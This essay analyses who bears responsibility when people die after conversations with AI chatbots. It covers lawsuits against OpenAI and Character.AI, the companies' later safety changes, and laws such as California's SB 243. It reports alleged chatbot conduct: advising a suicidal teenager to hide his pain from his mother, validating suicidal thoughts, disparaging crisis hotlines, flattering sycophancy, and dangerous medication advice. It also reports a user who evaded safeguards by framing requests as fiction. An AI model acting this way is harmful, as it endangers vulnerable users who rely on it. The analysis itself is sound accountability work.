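Voinea and colleagues think that talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging with fiction. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared readers to children playing make-believe. A horror film about snakes can frighten viewers who know they are in no danger. Similarly, a user can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is a person. A woman called Ayrin set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend named Leo. She said she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. Unlike a reader of Dostoevsky, Ayrin could influence the character. She chose Leo's personality, and ChatGPT then made up two other lovers for him.

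The comparison covers four points:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's control | Complete before publication, almost none afterwards | Sets the rules and can revise them later | Sets the personality and limits and can revise them later |
| Changeability | Every reader gets the same story | Players can change parts of it | Adapts to each user |
| Engagement | Readers interpret what the author wrote | Players act within the rules | Users help to write the conversation |
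| Continuity | Ends with the book | Usually has stopping points | Available at any hour and need never end |

The more users contribute, the less the maker controls the content. A company could therefore say that Ayrin was partly the author of Leo, whereas Goethe wrote every word of *Werther*. Voinea and colleagues agree that users are co-creators, but they argue that companies can still be to blame:

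1. People are to blame for a harm if a reasonably prudent person in their place could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it, and they failed to take them.
2. A chatbot company can foresee the general kinds of harm its product may do, because it can monitor conversations and knows how it designed the product.
3. It can make such harm less likely, because it can update the chatbot at any time.
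4. So if it does not take reasonable steps, it is to blame for harm of those kinds, even though it cannot predict or control each reply.

Goethe could not know that a particular reader was in despair, or revise the copy in that reader's hands. Game developers can do more; Riot Games, for example, analyses the behaviour of *League of Legends* players to detect abuse and intervenes automatically. A chatbot company can also examine individual conversations. Replika's developer changed the software when its chatbots sexually harassed users.

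Voinea and colleagues also point to design choices that make it harder for users to remember that they are talking to a chatbot. Companies present their chatbots in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, give them memories and let them produce lines such as "I missed you so much". So a company that encourages this confusion cannot treat it as the user's mistake.

The argument depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Any company with a billion users can foresee that some of them will come to harm, but that description is too broad to be useful because it doesn't suggest a precaution. "Our chatbot may discourage a suicidal teenager from talking to his parents" is specific enough, since staff can look for such replies and train the model not to give them. So is "People will change the dose of a prescribed drug on our chatbot's advice."

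### Models that nobody monitors

The second and third steps fit ChatGPT well, but not open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't see the conversations or update the downloaded copies.

If a small firm sells an AI companion built on such a model, the argument applies to the firm instead. If a man runs the model on his own laptop, no company can monitor or update it. That may be why he chose it, since people have good reasons to want a private conversation.

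The developer of an open-weight model is in a position rather like Goethe's, with plenty of control before publication and almost none afterwards. But unlike Goethe, the developer can test its work on thousands of simulated conversations before releasing it. It should also take more care beforehand because it will lose control later, just as engineers test a satellite more thoroughly than a lamp because nobody can repair it in orbit. Voinea and colleagues accept that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, a company may have to withdraw its chatbot or not release it at all. An open-weight developer cannot withdraw its model, so it has to make that decision before publication.

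A developer that has tested its model and warned people about the remaining risks may have done all it should. If a man running the model on his laptop then removes the safeguards, he bears much more of the responsibility than Adam Raine could have, provided he is an adult and well enough to understand what he is doing.

### Users who are not pretending

"Fiction" describes Ayrin's relationship with Leo well, but it fits poorly for several of the conversations that ended in a death. Thongbue Wongbandue packed for New York because he thought a woman was expecting him. Bowen Wan wanted medical advice. People in a delusion also don't think they are playing a game. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

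Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that some users, including children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments, are more likely to confuse the fiction with reality. That addresses part of the problem, but Wan did not mistake a story for the truth. In her case, the chatbot is better compared to a medical handbook, whose publisher should check the doses and correct any errors. The main argument does not depend on the idea of fiction, because a company can monitor and update a chatbot whether or not its users are pretending.

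The idea of fiction could even help companies by making disclaimers look more effective than they are. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up, and Voinea and colleagues recommend making such reminders more systematic. But if Walton is right, people can be deeply moved by things they know are fictional. A reminder may correct a false belief, as it might have done for Wongbandue, but may not weaken an attachment that didn't depend on such a belief.

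### What does OpenAI's defence show?

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI stated that Adam's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also made a fallback argument, which Futurism quoted, that if anything can count as a cause, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". If Adam's conduct caused his death in part, OpenAI's conduct may also have caused it in part. Lawyers routinely offer alternatives such as "in whole or in part", so the wording doesn't commit OpenAI to either.

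*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind will turn on causation and on the facts of each case. For the moral question, it helps to separate the facts that bear on causation from those that bear on fault:

| OpenAI's point | Does it bear on causation? | Does it bear on OpenAI's fault? |
|---|---|---|
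| Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years | Yes, he might have died anyway | Yes, but against OpenAI if it could have known |
| He found information elsewhere | Yes, but only for the information | No |
| He got round the safeguards | No, the replies still reached him | Yes, if the deception was convincing |
| He broke the terms of use | No | No |
| ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times | A little | Yes, as evidence of some care |

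Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, although a chatbot can contribute to the death of someone already in danger. Those thoughts also count against OpenAI on the question of fault, because OpenAI itself says Adam told ChatGPT about them, and someone who learns that a person is fragile has to be more careful with him.

OpenAI also stated that Adam had obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI service and a website. If this is true, the information ChatGPT gave him may have made less difference. But ChatGPT also advised Adam to keep his pain from his mother, which a website that offers everybody the same facts did not do.

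The referrals are the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because any of them might have worked. But they also suggest that the model repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and each additional referral makes it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know about them. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Even if 100 referrals had each answered a different one of those messages, 277 would have had no referral. The reply of 27 March also advised Adam against the kind of step that a referral to trusted people is meant to encourage.

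Whether Adam's evasion of the safeguards excuses OpenAI depends on what its systems already had on record. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a boy with an excellent forged ID is not to blame, but she loses that excuse if he has been telling her about his homework for months. Adam sometimes claimed to be writing about a character, but his other messages were about himself, and ChatGPT had allegedly stored his age.

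A user's breach of the terms of use does not affect the answer to either question, though it may matter for liability. A house rule against drunkenness does not excuse a bar for serving a man his twelfth drink. The rule that under-18s need a parent's consent would count as a precaution if OpenAI had checked for consent. Because it did not, the rule is mainly useful to the company's lawyers as a defence after something has gone wrong.

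### Does a person's own decision relieve everyone else?

Much of the appeal of the misuse defence comes from an older principle defended by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. When someone freely and deliberately brings about a harm, knowing what he is doing, people who merely gave him the opportunity did not cause it. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. As it is about to go out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on it and the forest burns down. The second man caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

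Applied to a suicide, the reasoning would be:

1. A free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain between what others did earlier and the harm.
2. A person who dies by suicide acts freely, deliberately and with full information.
3. So nobody who acted earlier caused the death.

The first step does not protect people whose job was to prevent the act in question. Nurses who leave a suicidal patient unattended cannot say that his decision relieved them of responsibility, because they were supposed to be watching him to prevent it. OpenAI is not a hospital, but it had accepted part of such a duty when it instructed the model, in its rules of February 2025, to try to prevent imminent harm. The principle also gives less protection to people who encourage an act than to those who only provide the opportunity. The man with the cigarette would not be innocent if he had spent months persuading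 the other person to burn down the forest.

The second step is often false, because people's choices vary in how free and informed they are. Adam was 16. American law lets a 16-year-old drive but not vote or buy alcohol, and it lets him back out of most contracts. Adults have most reason to doubt a teenager's judgement when a decision is irreversible. Adam's decision may not have been settled, since he reportedly wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him.

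The case of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian, is harder because people normally presume that adults can decide for themselves. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. She alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that it validated them and criticised her partner and crisis hotlines, according to FBC News' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Kristie's lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* that this went on for months.

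Illness or delusion could weaken the presumption for an adult like her. Depression can make a person certain that a temporary state will never end, and then her decision rests on a mistake. A diagnosis isn't enough to show this, since people with depression make sound decisions every day. As for delusion, if the Belgian man really believed that an AI would save the planet in return for his life, he was badly misinformed about what his death would achieve.

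The third is manipulation. Most definitions require intent, which a chatbot may be unable to have. But a user who is told for months that her partner is no good and that hotlines are useless becomes less aware of her alternatives, whether or not anyone intended it. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's statements about hotlines made Carrier's decision less informed. They were also a terrible thing to tell someone in crisis, and would have been even if she had ignored them and lived.

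This reasoning need not imply, as some people will object, that every suicide is unfree and so no one can rationally choose to die. Several countries let doctors help some seriously ill patients to die, but only after checking the patient's condition, her understanding and how firmly she wishes to die. Even a strong supporter of those laws can see that no such checks took place in these conversations.

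An adult's freedom affects what a company should do. The company may have to alert a 16-year-old's parents, but alerting a 24-year-old's mother without the user's permission could be a serious intrusion, and some adults would stop confiding in anyone if this happened. So OpenAI may have owed Carrier fewer interventions than it owed Adam, but it owed her equally good replies.

Wan did not decide to die, so the second step does not describe her case. The issue is whether she knowingly accepted a risk. The Straits Times reported that doctors considered her plan unsafe because it could trigger seizures. She was a software engineer at Amazon and could have understood a clear warning. Her repeated questions show that she suspected some danger. But if, as her parents allege, she asked whether her symptoms were dangerous and ChatGPT explained them as part of recovery, it deprived her of the knowledge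 she needed to accept the risk.

Wan had a larger share of the responsibility than Adam in that she was an adult, she had a doctor, and ChatGPT sometimes advised her to trust doctors, but a smaller share in that she was trying to protect her ability to work.

### What could families, doctors and friends have known?

Parents have far stronger duties to a child than any company has, but they can't respond to a danger they don't know about. The signs a parent can see usually have innocent explanations. Adam had lost his place on the basketball team and moved to online schooling because of an illness, and many teenagers would become withdrawn after that.

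Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, took up painting before he died. One picture shows swirling colours behind what looks like a thick black fence with chains across the top. A message on the back describes a flourishing mind that suffers. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father, Charbel, says the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. The painting might have alarmed someone who had read those sessions, but a parent who had not could reasonably have taken it for a gloomy teenager's art.

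General warnings do not solve this problem. Sam Nelson's parents allege in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that he died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after following ChatGPT's medical advice. His mother had often talked to him about internet safety, but such talks are usually about strangers. To warn him about this risk, a parent would have had to know that a homework tool might also give advice about drugs.

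Wongbandue's family met the knowledge condition. They knew about his trip and tried to talk him out of it, but he was an adult and they had little control over what he did. The Raines had some control over their son's phone but lacked the knowledge. It is hard to see what either family did wrong.

Friends and partners usually have weaker duties, though they sometimes know more. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI stated that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. If he was right, their silence may have contributed to his death. But this is only his account, and a boy in despair may have thought a hint was clearer than it was. His account also does little to reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because a boy who says that nobody is listening needs more care from whoever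 he is telling.

Doctors can act only on what patients tell them or what they find in tests or records. Wan allegedly went from her full dose to nothing in roughly 25 days. American pharmacies commonly dispense 30- or 90-day supplies, so she could have stopped completely before anyone noticed an unused prescription. A doctor who had dismissed her worries about her memory would share responsibility for giving her a reason to seek advice elsewhere. Clinicians now have more reason than in 2024 to ask patients what they discuss with chatbots.

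Both the Raines and Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged concealment. Parents who could not have known are not to blame, whether a chatbot encouraged their son to keep quiet or he did so on his own.

It affects the company's share of responsibility much more. If ChatGPT's advice is the reason a doctor or a mother did not find out about a user's suicidal thoughts, OpenAI cannot blame them for failing to act. It is hard to show that the advice made a difference, because many teenagers hide suicidal thoughts anyway. Adam's log is fairly good evidence that it did, since he had just told ChatGPT about a difficult conversation with his mother and was apparently still considering whether to confide in her.

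### Do the shares have to add up to 100 per cent?

Jurors often have to divide fault into percentages. Suppose a court values a family's loss at $1 million, and the jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the company and 30 per cent to the user. The company might then pay $700,000. The shares have to add up to 100 per cent because they divide one sum, and the family should not be paid twice for the same loss.

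Blame has no fixed total. A manager who switches off a filter to save money is reckless, and is no less reckless if a manager at another company turns out to have done the same thing to the same user. When researchers let people rate each party separately, the ratings do not add up to 100. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments on bank hacking, the average ratings for the AI and the user added up to 123 in one story and 134 in another.

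Still, one person's share of the blame sometimes shrinks when another's grows, because the same fact can affect both. If a reviewer who dismissed a warning turns out to have had only 11 seconds for each user, she seems less to blame and the manager who set her workload seems more so. Her share shrinks because she had little control, not because the manager is more to blame. She would be excused just as much if a power cut had left her 11 seconds.

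Suppose two boys send a chatbot identical messages and receive identical replies. One has attentive parents and the other has neglectful ones, but the company cannot tell which is which. If both boys die, the neglectful parents are more to blame than the attentive ones. The company is equally to blame in both cases, because it knew the same things and made the same choices. A bereaved family can therefore fairly blame a company even if the family made mistakes too.

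Parents' conduct can affect how much the company is to blame if the company reasonably relied on them. Suppose it warns a mother that her son is in danger, and she promises to get him help but does nothing. The company is less to blame than if it had told nobody, because warning her was sensible. It deserves the same credit for the warning whether or not she keeps her promise.

The absence of a fixed total can also work against the families, because proving that OpenAI behaved badly does not show that nobody else did. Kiener's point that several people can each owe a full answer for one death applies outside the company too. For example, a friend who had promised to keep Adam's secret might feel that he owed the Raines an explanation.

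### Is there any point in blaming the dead?

People who blame someone usually want a response, such as an explanation, an apology or a change in behaviour, and a dead person cannot give one. People still blame dead tyrants, partly out of respect for their victims, but the main victim of Adam's death was Adam. Relatives of someone who has died by suicide are sometimes angry with that person, and nobody should tell them not to be. Their anger is between them and the person they have lost, and a company cannot use it to reduce its responsibility.

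Publicly blaming the dead may also do harm. Some people who are thinking about suicide already feel they are a burden, and more shame could make them less likely to ask for help.

Even so, OpenAI's employees are entitled to a fair hearing, which requires discussing what the user did. If Adam hid his intentions, that affects what they could have known. OpenAI wrote that its answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", and some of those facts are relevant to causation. But the company could have presented them without calling his conduct misuse. Adam told a product designed for conversation that he wanted to die, and the word "misuse" makes that sound like a customer mishandling a tool.

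Investigating each party's share of responsibility can also hurt people who are grieving. In September 2025 OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of the people who attended, and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Some of those people may know what Adam told his friends, or whether an adult missed a warning. But they would have to answer questions from a company's lawyers about a boy who had recently died, and many of them probably already wonder whether they could have saved him.

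## What has made AI companies change their chatbots so far?

Chatbot companies have changed their products many times since the Belgian man died in 2023. Most of the changes came soon after someone outside the company had embarrassed or sued it, which suggests that pressure works. But these companies also retrain their models every few months for other reasons, so a lawsuit may not have caused the change that followed it. The safeguards a company announces also may not work.

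| Change | What came before it | How long it took | What outside tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai adds a crisis message (March 2023) | Press reports of a death | Days | Harmful replies continued |
| Character.AI adds a crisis pop-up and limits for minors (October 2024) | Megan Garcia's lawsuit | Almost eight months after her son's death | Harmful replies continued |
| Meta restricts chats with teenagers (August 2025) | Press reports | Two weeks | No test known |
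| OpenAI adds parental controls (September 2025) | The Raines' lawsuit, then regulators | 34 days after the lawsuit | Alerts often failed |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors (November 2025) | Lawsuits, press reports and regulators' questions | 13 months after the first lawsuit | No test known |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT (February 2026) | More lawsuits, but also falling use | Three months after those lawsuits | Newer models encourage suicide less often |
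| OpenAI alerts police more readily (February 2026) | A mass shooting, press reports and a government summons | About two weeks after the shooting | Very hard to test |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | A lawsuit by the state of Florida | Two months | Mixed results |

### Companion apps

Chai acted before any family had sued it. When the widow's story came out in March 2023, the company added a message offering help when a conversation turned to suicide, and showed journalists a screenshot of it. Reporters from Vice then tried the app and still got dangerous replies. A company can put a notice under a reply within days, but the notice doesn't change the model that wrote the reply.

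Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and Character.AI announced new safeguards in October, as his mother's lawsuit became public. These included a pop-up with a crisis line, changes to the model for minors and a notice after an hour's use. In December, days after two families in Texas sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. Yet in September 2025 the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of chats on accounts registered to children, or one every four or five minutes. The groups had no earlier results for comparison, so the replies may have improved from an even worse start, but this is still a terrible result after a year of announced safeguards.

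On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month. Its stated reasons included recent news reports and questions from regulators. This statement is better evidence of outside influence than timing alone, because companies usually prefer to present safety measures as their own idea. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. The day before the announcement, a group of senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Garcia's lawsuit had by then been public for a year without producing a ban, so the combined pressure probably led to the decision.

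Meta's changes did little for people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who died at 76. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" still flirting with users and suggesting meetings. Reuters published Wongbandue's story on 14 August 2025, and the same day reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted that passage after Reuters asked about it. Two weeks after the reports, it announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, but the new rules didn't cover adults.

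### OpenAI after the Raines sued

OpenAI published its plans for handling crises on the day the Raines sued. It said it had intended to wait until its next major update, but recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had persuaded it to publish sooner. Publicity about such cases seems to have brought the announcement forward, though part of the work was already under way. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break.

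OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to the company about deaths linked to chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry, and Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had testified before a Senate committee. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these events. But parental controls were one of the Raines' demands, and OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for almost three years without them. The Raines also demanded age verification. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a weaker version, in which software guesses a user's age from information such as the times of day they are active and the topics they discuss.

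The best independent evidence about these measures is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families. Its staff tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

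Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role play, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch. ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. The testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but they received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

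One argument for delaying alerts until warning signs accumulate is that fewer of them will be false alarms. Such a system might well have alerted the Raines if they had linked their son's account to their own. But a parent who expects an alert whenever a child writes about suicide will be reassured when none comes, and some suicidal crises begin and end in a single evening, which may be too short for enough warning signs to accumulate.

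Testers registered accounts to adults, and the age software never switched those accounts to the teenage settings, even after many days of use in which a tester wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A teenager who enters a false birth year may therefore get none of the new protections.

The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep them off it for now, although it gets part of its money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, which could give it a reason to be lenient. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in the same weeks as it launched the new settings. Comparing tests from before and after the launch therefore shows what teenagers were getting, but not how much of the difference came from the settings.

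### The model that users wanted back

Complaints from users have produced some of OpenAI's quickest changes. In April 2025, after users mocked GPT-4o's flattering replies online, OpenAI began withdrawing the update that caused them within four days of its release. On 7 August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for everybody. Many users complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

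The Raines' lawsuit cannot have caused the August removal, because they sued 19 days after it. The two episodes show that users' complaints do not reliably make chatbots safer. Complaints in April pushed OpenAI away from flattery, but those in August pushed it back towards a model that had done worse in OpenAI's own tests of conversations about self-harm.

In November 2025 OpenAI was sued on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

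The lawsuits may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the model, since a company gains little by keeping a product online for so few people when plaintiffs in a dozen lawsuits call it defective. But companies regularly retire old models, and OpenAI removed several others from ChatGPT on the same day.

### When OpenAI calls the police

A school shooting in Canada led OpenAI to change its rules on alerting the police. In 2025, its staff noticed messages about gun violence from a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and some thought the messages pointed to real violence. The company's leaders decided that the messages did not meet its threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police. Eight people died in the shooting on 10 February 2026.

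After journalists reported the staff's discussion, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened to impose new safeguards if the company did not introduce them itself. Before the end of the month, OpenAI announced looser criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before staff could make a referral. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have referred this account under the new criteria.

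The victims' families sued after the change, so their suits cannot have caused it. They filed seven suits in federal court on 29 April, according to Michigan Public (2026). Sam Altman had apologised publicly the week before. According to a summary by Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that also represents the Raines, the complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police, and that the company again did nothing when the user opened a second account.

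This is the clearest case in which employees saw a danger first, but what they said led to no changes for months. The new criteria came about two weeks after the shooting, once journalists and ministers also knew what the employees had seen.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge OpenAI's new criteria for referring users to the police. Researchers cannot test them by sending the company fake plans for a massacre. They would need OpenAI to disclose how many users it refers and how many of those referrals prove to be false alarms.

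The change also concerned violence against other people. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer users at risk of harming themselves to the police because it wanted to protect their privacy. It later made an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

In court, OpenAI has argued that its duties are narrower. A woman has sued the company over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case differs from Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had discussed the account beforehand. But a company can promise to alert the police more often without accepting a duty to do so, and it can easily withdraw that promise.

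### What have the courts decided?

Courts have decided very little about who is responsible. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders and Google. She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it.

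The judge's ruling meant that the companies would have to hand over evidence and might face a jury, though it did not establish that any of Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on confidential terms. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it leaves no finding of fault. The public still does not know who at Character.AI decided that a 14-year-old could have a romance with its product.

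*Raine v. OpenAI* has moved slowly. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits on 3 February 2026 so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. There is a good argument for it, since many of the suits concern the same model, and the same engineers would otherwise have to testify a dozen times. But the order also paused every case until a coordinating judge took over, and it stopped the families from filing motions to obtain evidence in the meantime. The Raines therefore have to wait longer to find out who saw the warnings about their son.

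Six months later Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of the main disputes, over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that somebody was careless. The distinction hardly matters morally, because a dangerous design harms people in the same way whether they buy it once or subscribe to it.

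In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Like Conway's ruling, this one only lets the case continue.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.

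The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that OpenAI assured the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, moved from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and collected children's data without proper consent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't represent eight independent investigations.

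A state could win a deception claim by showing that OpenAI misled parents about its testing, without having to prove, as in a wrongful death claim, that a particular child would have lived. Besides money, the states want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and protect users better, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They have reason to hope, because in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state.

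OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern events before ChatGPT for Teens came out. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the institute's tests partly support them.

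### What do current laws require?

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Garcia had testified in favour of it. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. A bot that only handles customer service is exempt. As signed in October 2025, the law requires a company that offers such a chatbot to:

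- tell users that it is an AI, if a reasonable person might take it for a human;
- follow and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors;
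- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar but shorter law since November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind all users, adults as well as children, every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Washington and Oregon passed comparable laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027.

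Nobody seems to have published data on how well companies comply. Compliance would be hard to measure because these laws mostly require a company to have a procedure, and a company can have one that often fails. So the institute's finding that one in four referrals was missed doesn't prove that OpenAI broke California's law.

The annual reports won't help much either. A high number of referrals could mean that a chatbot recognises danger well, that many of its users are in danger, or that it often gives hotline numbers to people who aren't. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, his conversations would have added more than 100 referrals to the total and looked like a success.

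The rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. A company can therefore avoid some duties by never checking ages, although it could hardly claim not to know the age of a user who has written that he is 13.

Of the five people who died, the California law would have covered the Belgian man and the two boys, at least formally. It might have helped Wongbandue if a clear notice had corrected his belief that Billie was a woman. None of its provisions address the case of Bowen Wan, who knew that ChatGPT was an AI and asked it about a medicine.

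SB 243 also can't explain the most drastic change so far, Character.AI's decision to stop offering minors open-ended chats. The company announced the decision 16 days after the governor signed SB 243, but that law lets minors use companion chatbots. On the day he signed it, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. The company may have worried more about the laws that legislators were still proposing than about the one they had passed.

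### How much has the pressure achieved?

Pressure almost certainly changed what companies did and when they did it. Character.AI cited outside pressure as a reason for its changes, and OpenAI adopted new criteria for alerting police within days of its meeting in Ottawa. OpenAI also added parental controls a month after the Raines sued. These controls required no breakthrough, and many games and streaming services already had them, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

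It is less clear that pressure made the replies safer. OpenAI's own test results improved in 2025, and newer models did better than older ones in Transluce's simulations. But models that are better at following complicated instructions are usually better at following safety rules too, so some of this progress might have happened without the lawsuits. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations on every major chatbot each month and checking whether companies improved faster after a lawsuit than rivals that had not been sued. No such study seems to exist yet.

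Pressure has also led companies to focus on dangers that were in the news. Most of the changes concern suicide, self-harm or children. By the time Wan died in February 2026, OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT to respond better to people in crisis, added parental controls and announced that it would estimate users' ages. None of these changes was meant for an adult who wanted to stop taking a prescribed drug. Sam Nelson had died nine months before her, allegedly after following ChatGPT's advice about drugs, but the press first reported his death in January 2026, weeks before hers.

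## Which duties, given to whom, would change company decisions?

Lawsuits and press reports have mostly pushed chatbot companies to deal with dangers that had already made the news. If someone at a company had a duty to look for new dangers, they might find them before a user died. Assigning that duty doesn't require settling who was to blame for earlier deaths.

### Duties without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) explains how people can share a duty without sharing guilt. Her example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer, an exporter and a contractor, who relied on subcontractors and on people sewing at home. When a factory mistreats its workers, the owner can plead that competitors would undercut him if he treated them better, and the retailer often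 has no legal responsibility for the factory.

Young uses the term "liability model" for the practice of singling out people who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly. She still applies it to managers who break labour law or bully their workers. She adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who takes part in the process that produces an injustice shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace the harm to their own actions. One practical reason she gives is that people who feel accused tend to look for an excuse or someone else to blame instead of changing anything.

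Shared responsibility need not be equal. According to a review of Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what others can ask of someone depends on that person's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. At a chatbot company, executives have the most power, and investors can best afford a delay. Engineers have little power individually, but a company could hardly launch a model if they all refused to work on it. Young thinks victims also share responsibility for change because they have the strongest interest in it. It would be cruel to tell a bereaved mother that she has a duty to campaign, though one such mother, Megan Garcia, chose to campaign.

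Young thinks people can fulfil their responsibility for sweatshops only through collective action, because no single retailer can end them. But OpenAI can change ChatGPT's replies in a day without anyone else's help. When one company has that much control, a duty that everybody shares is too vague, and each person can wait for the others to act.

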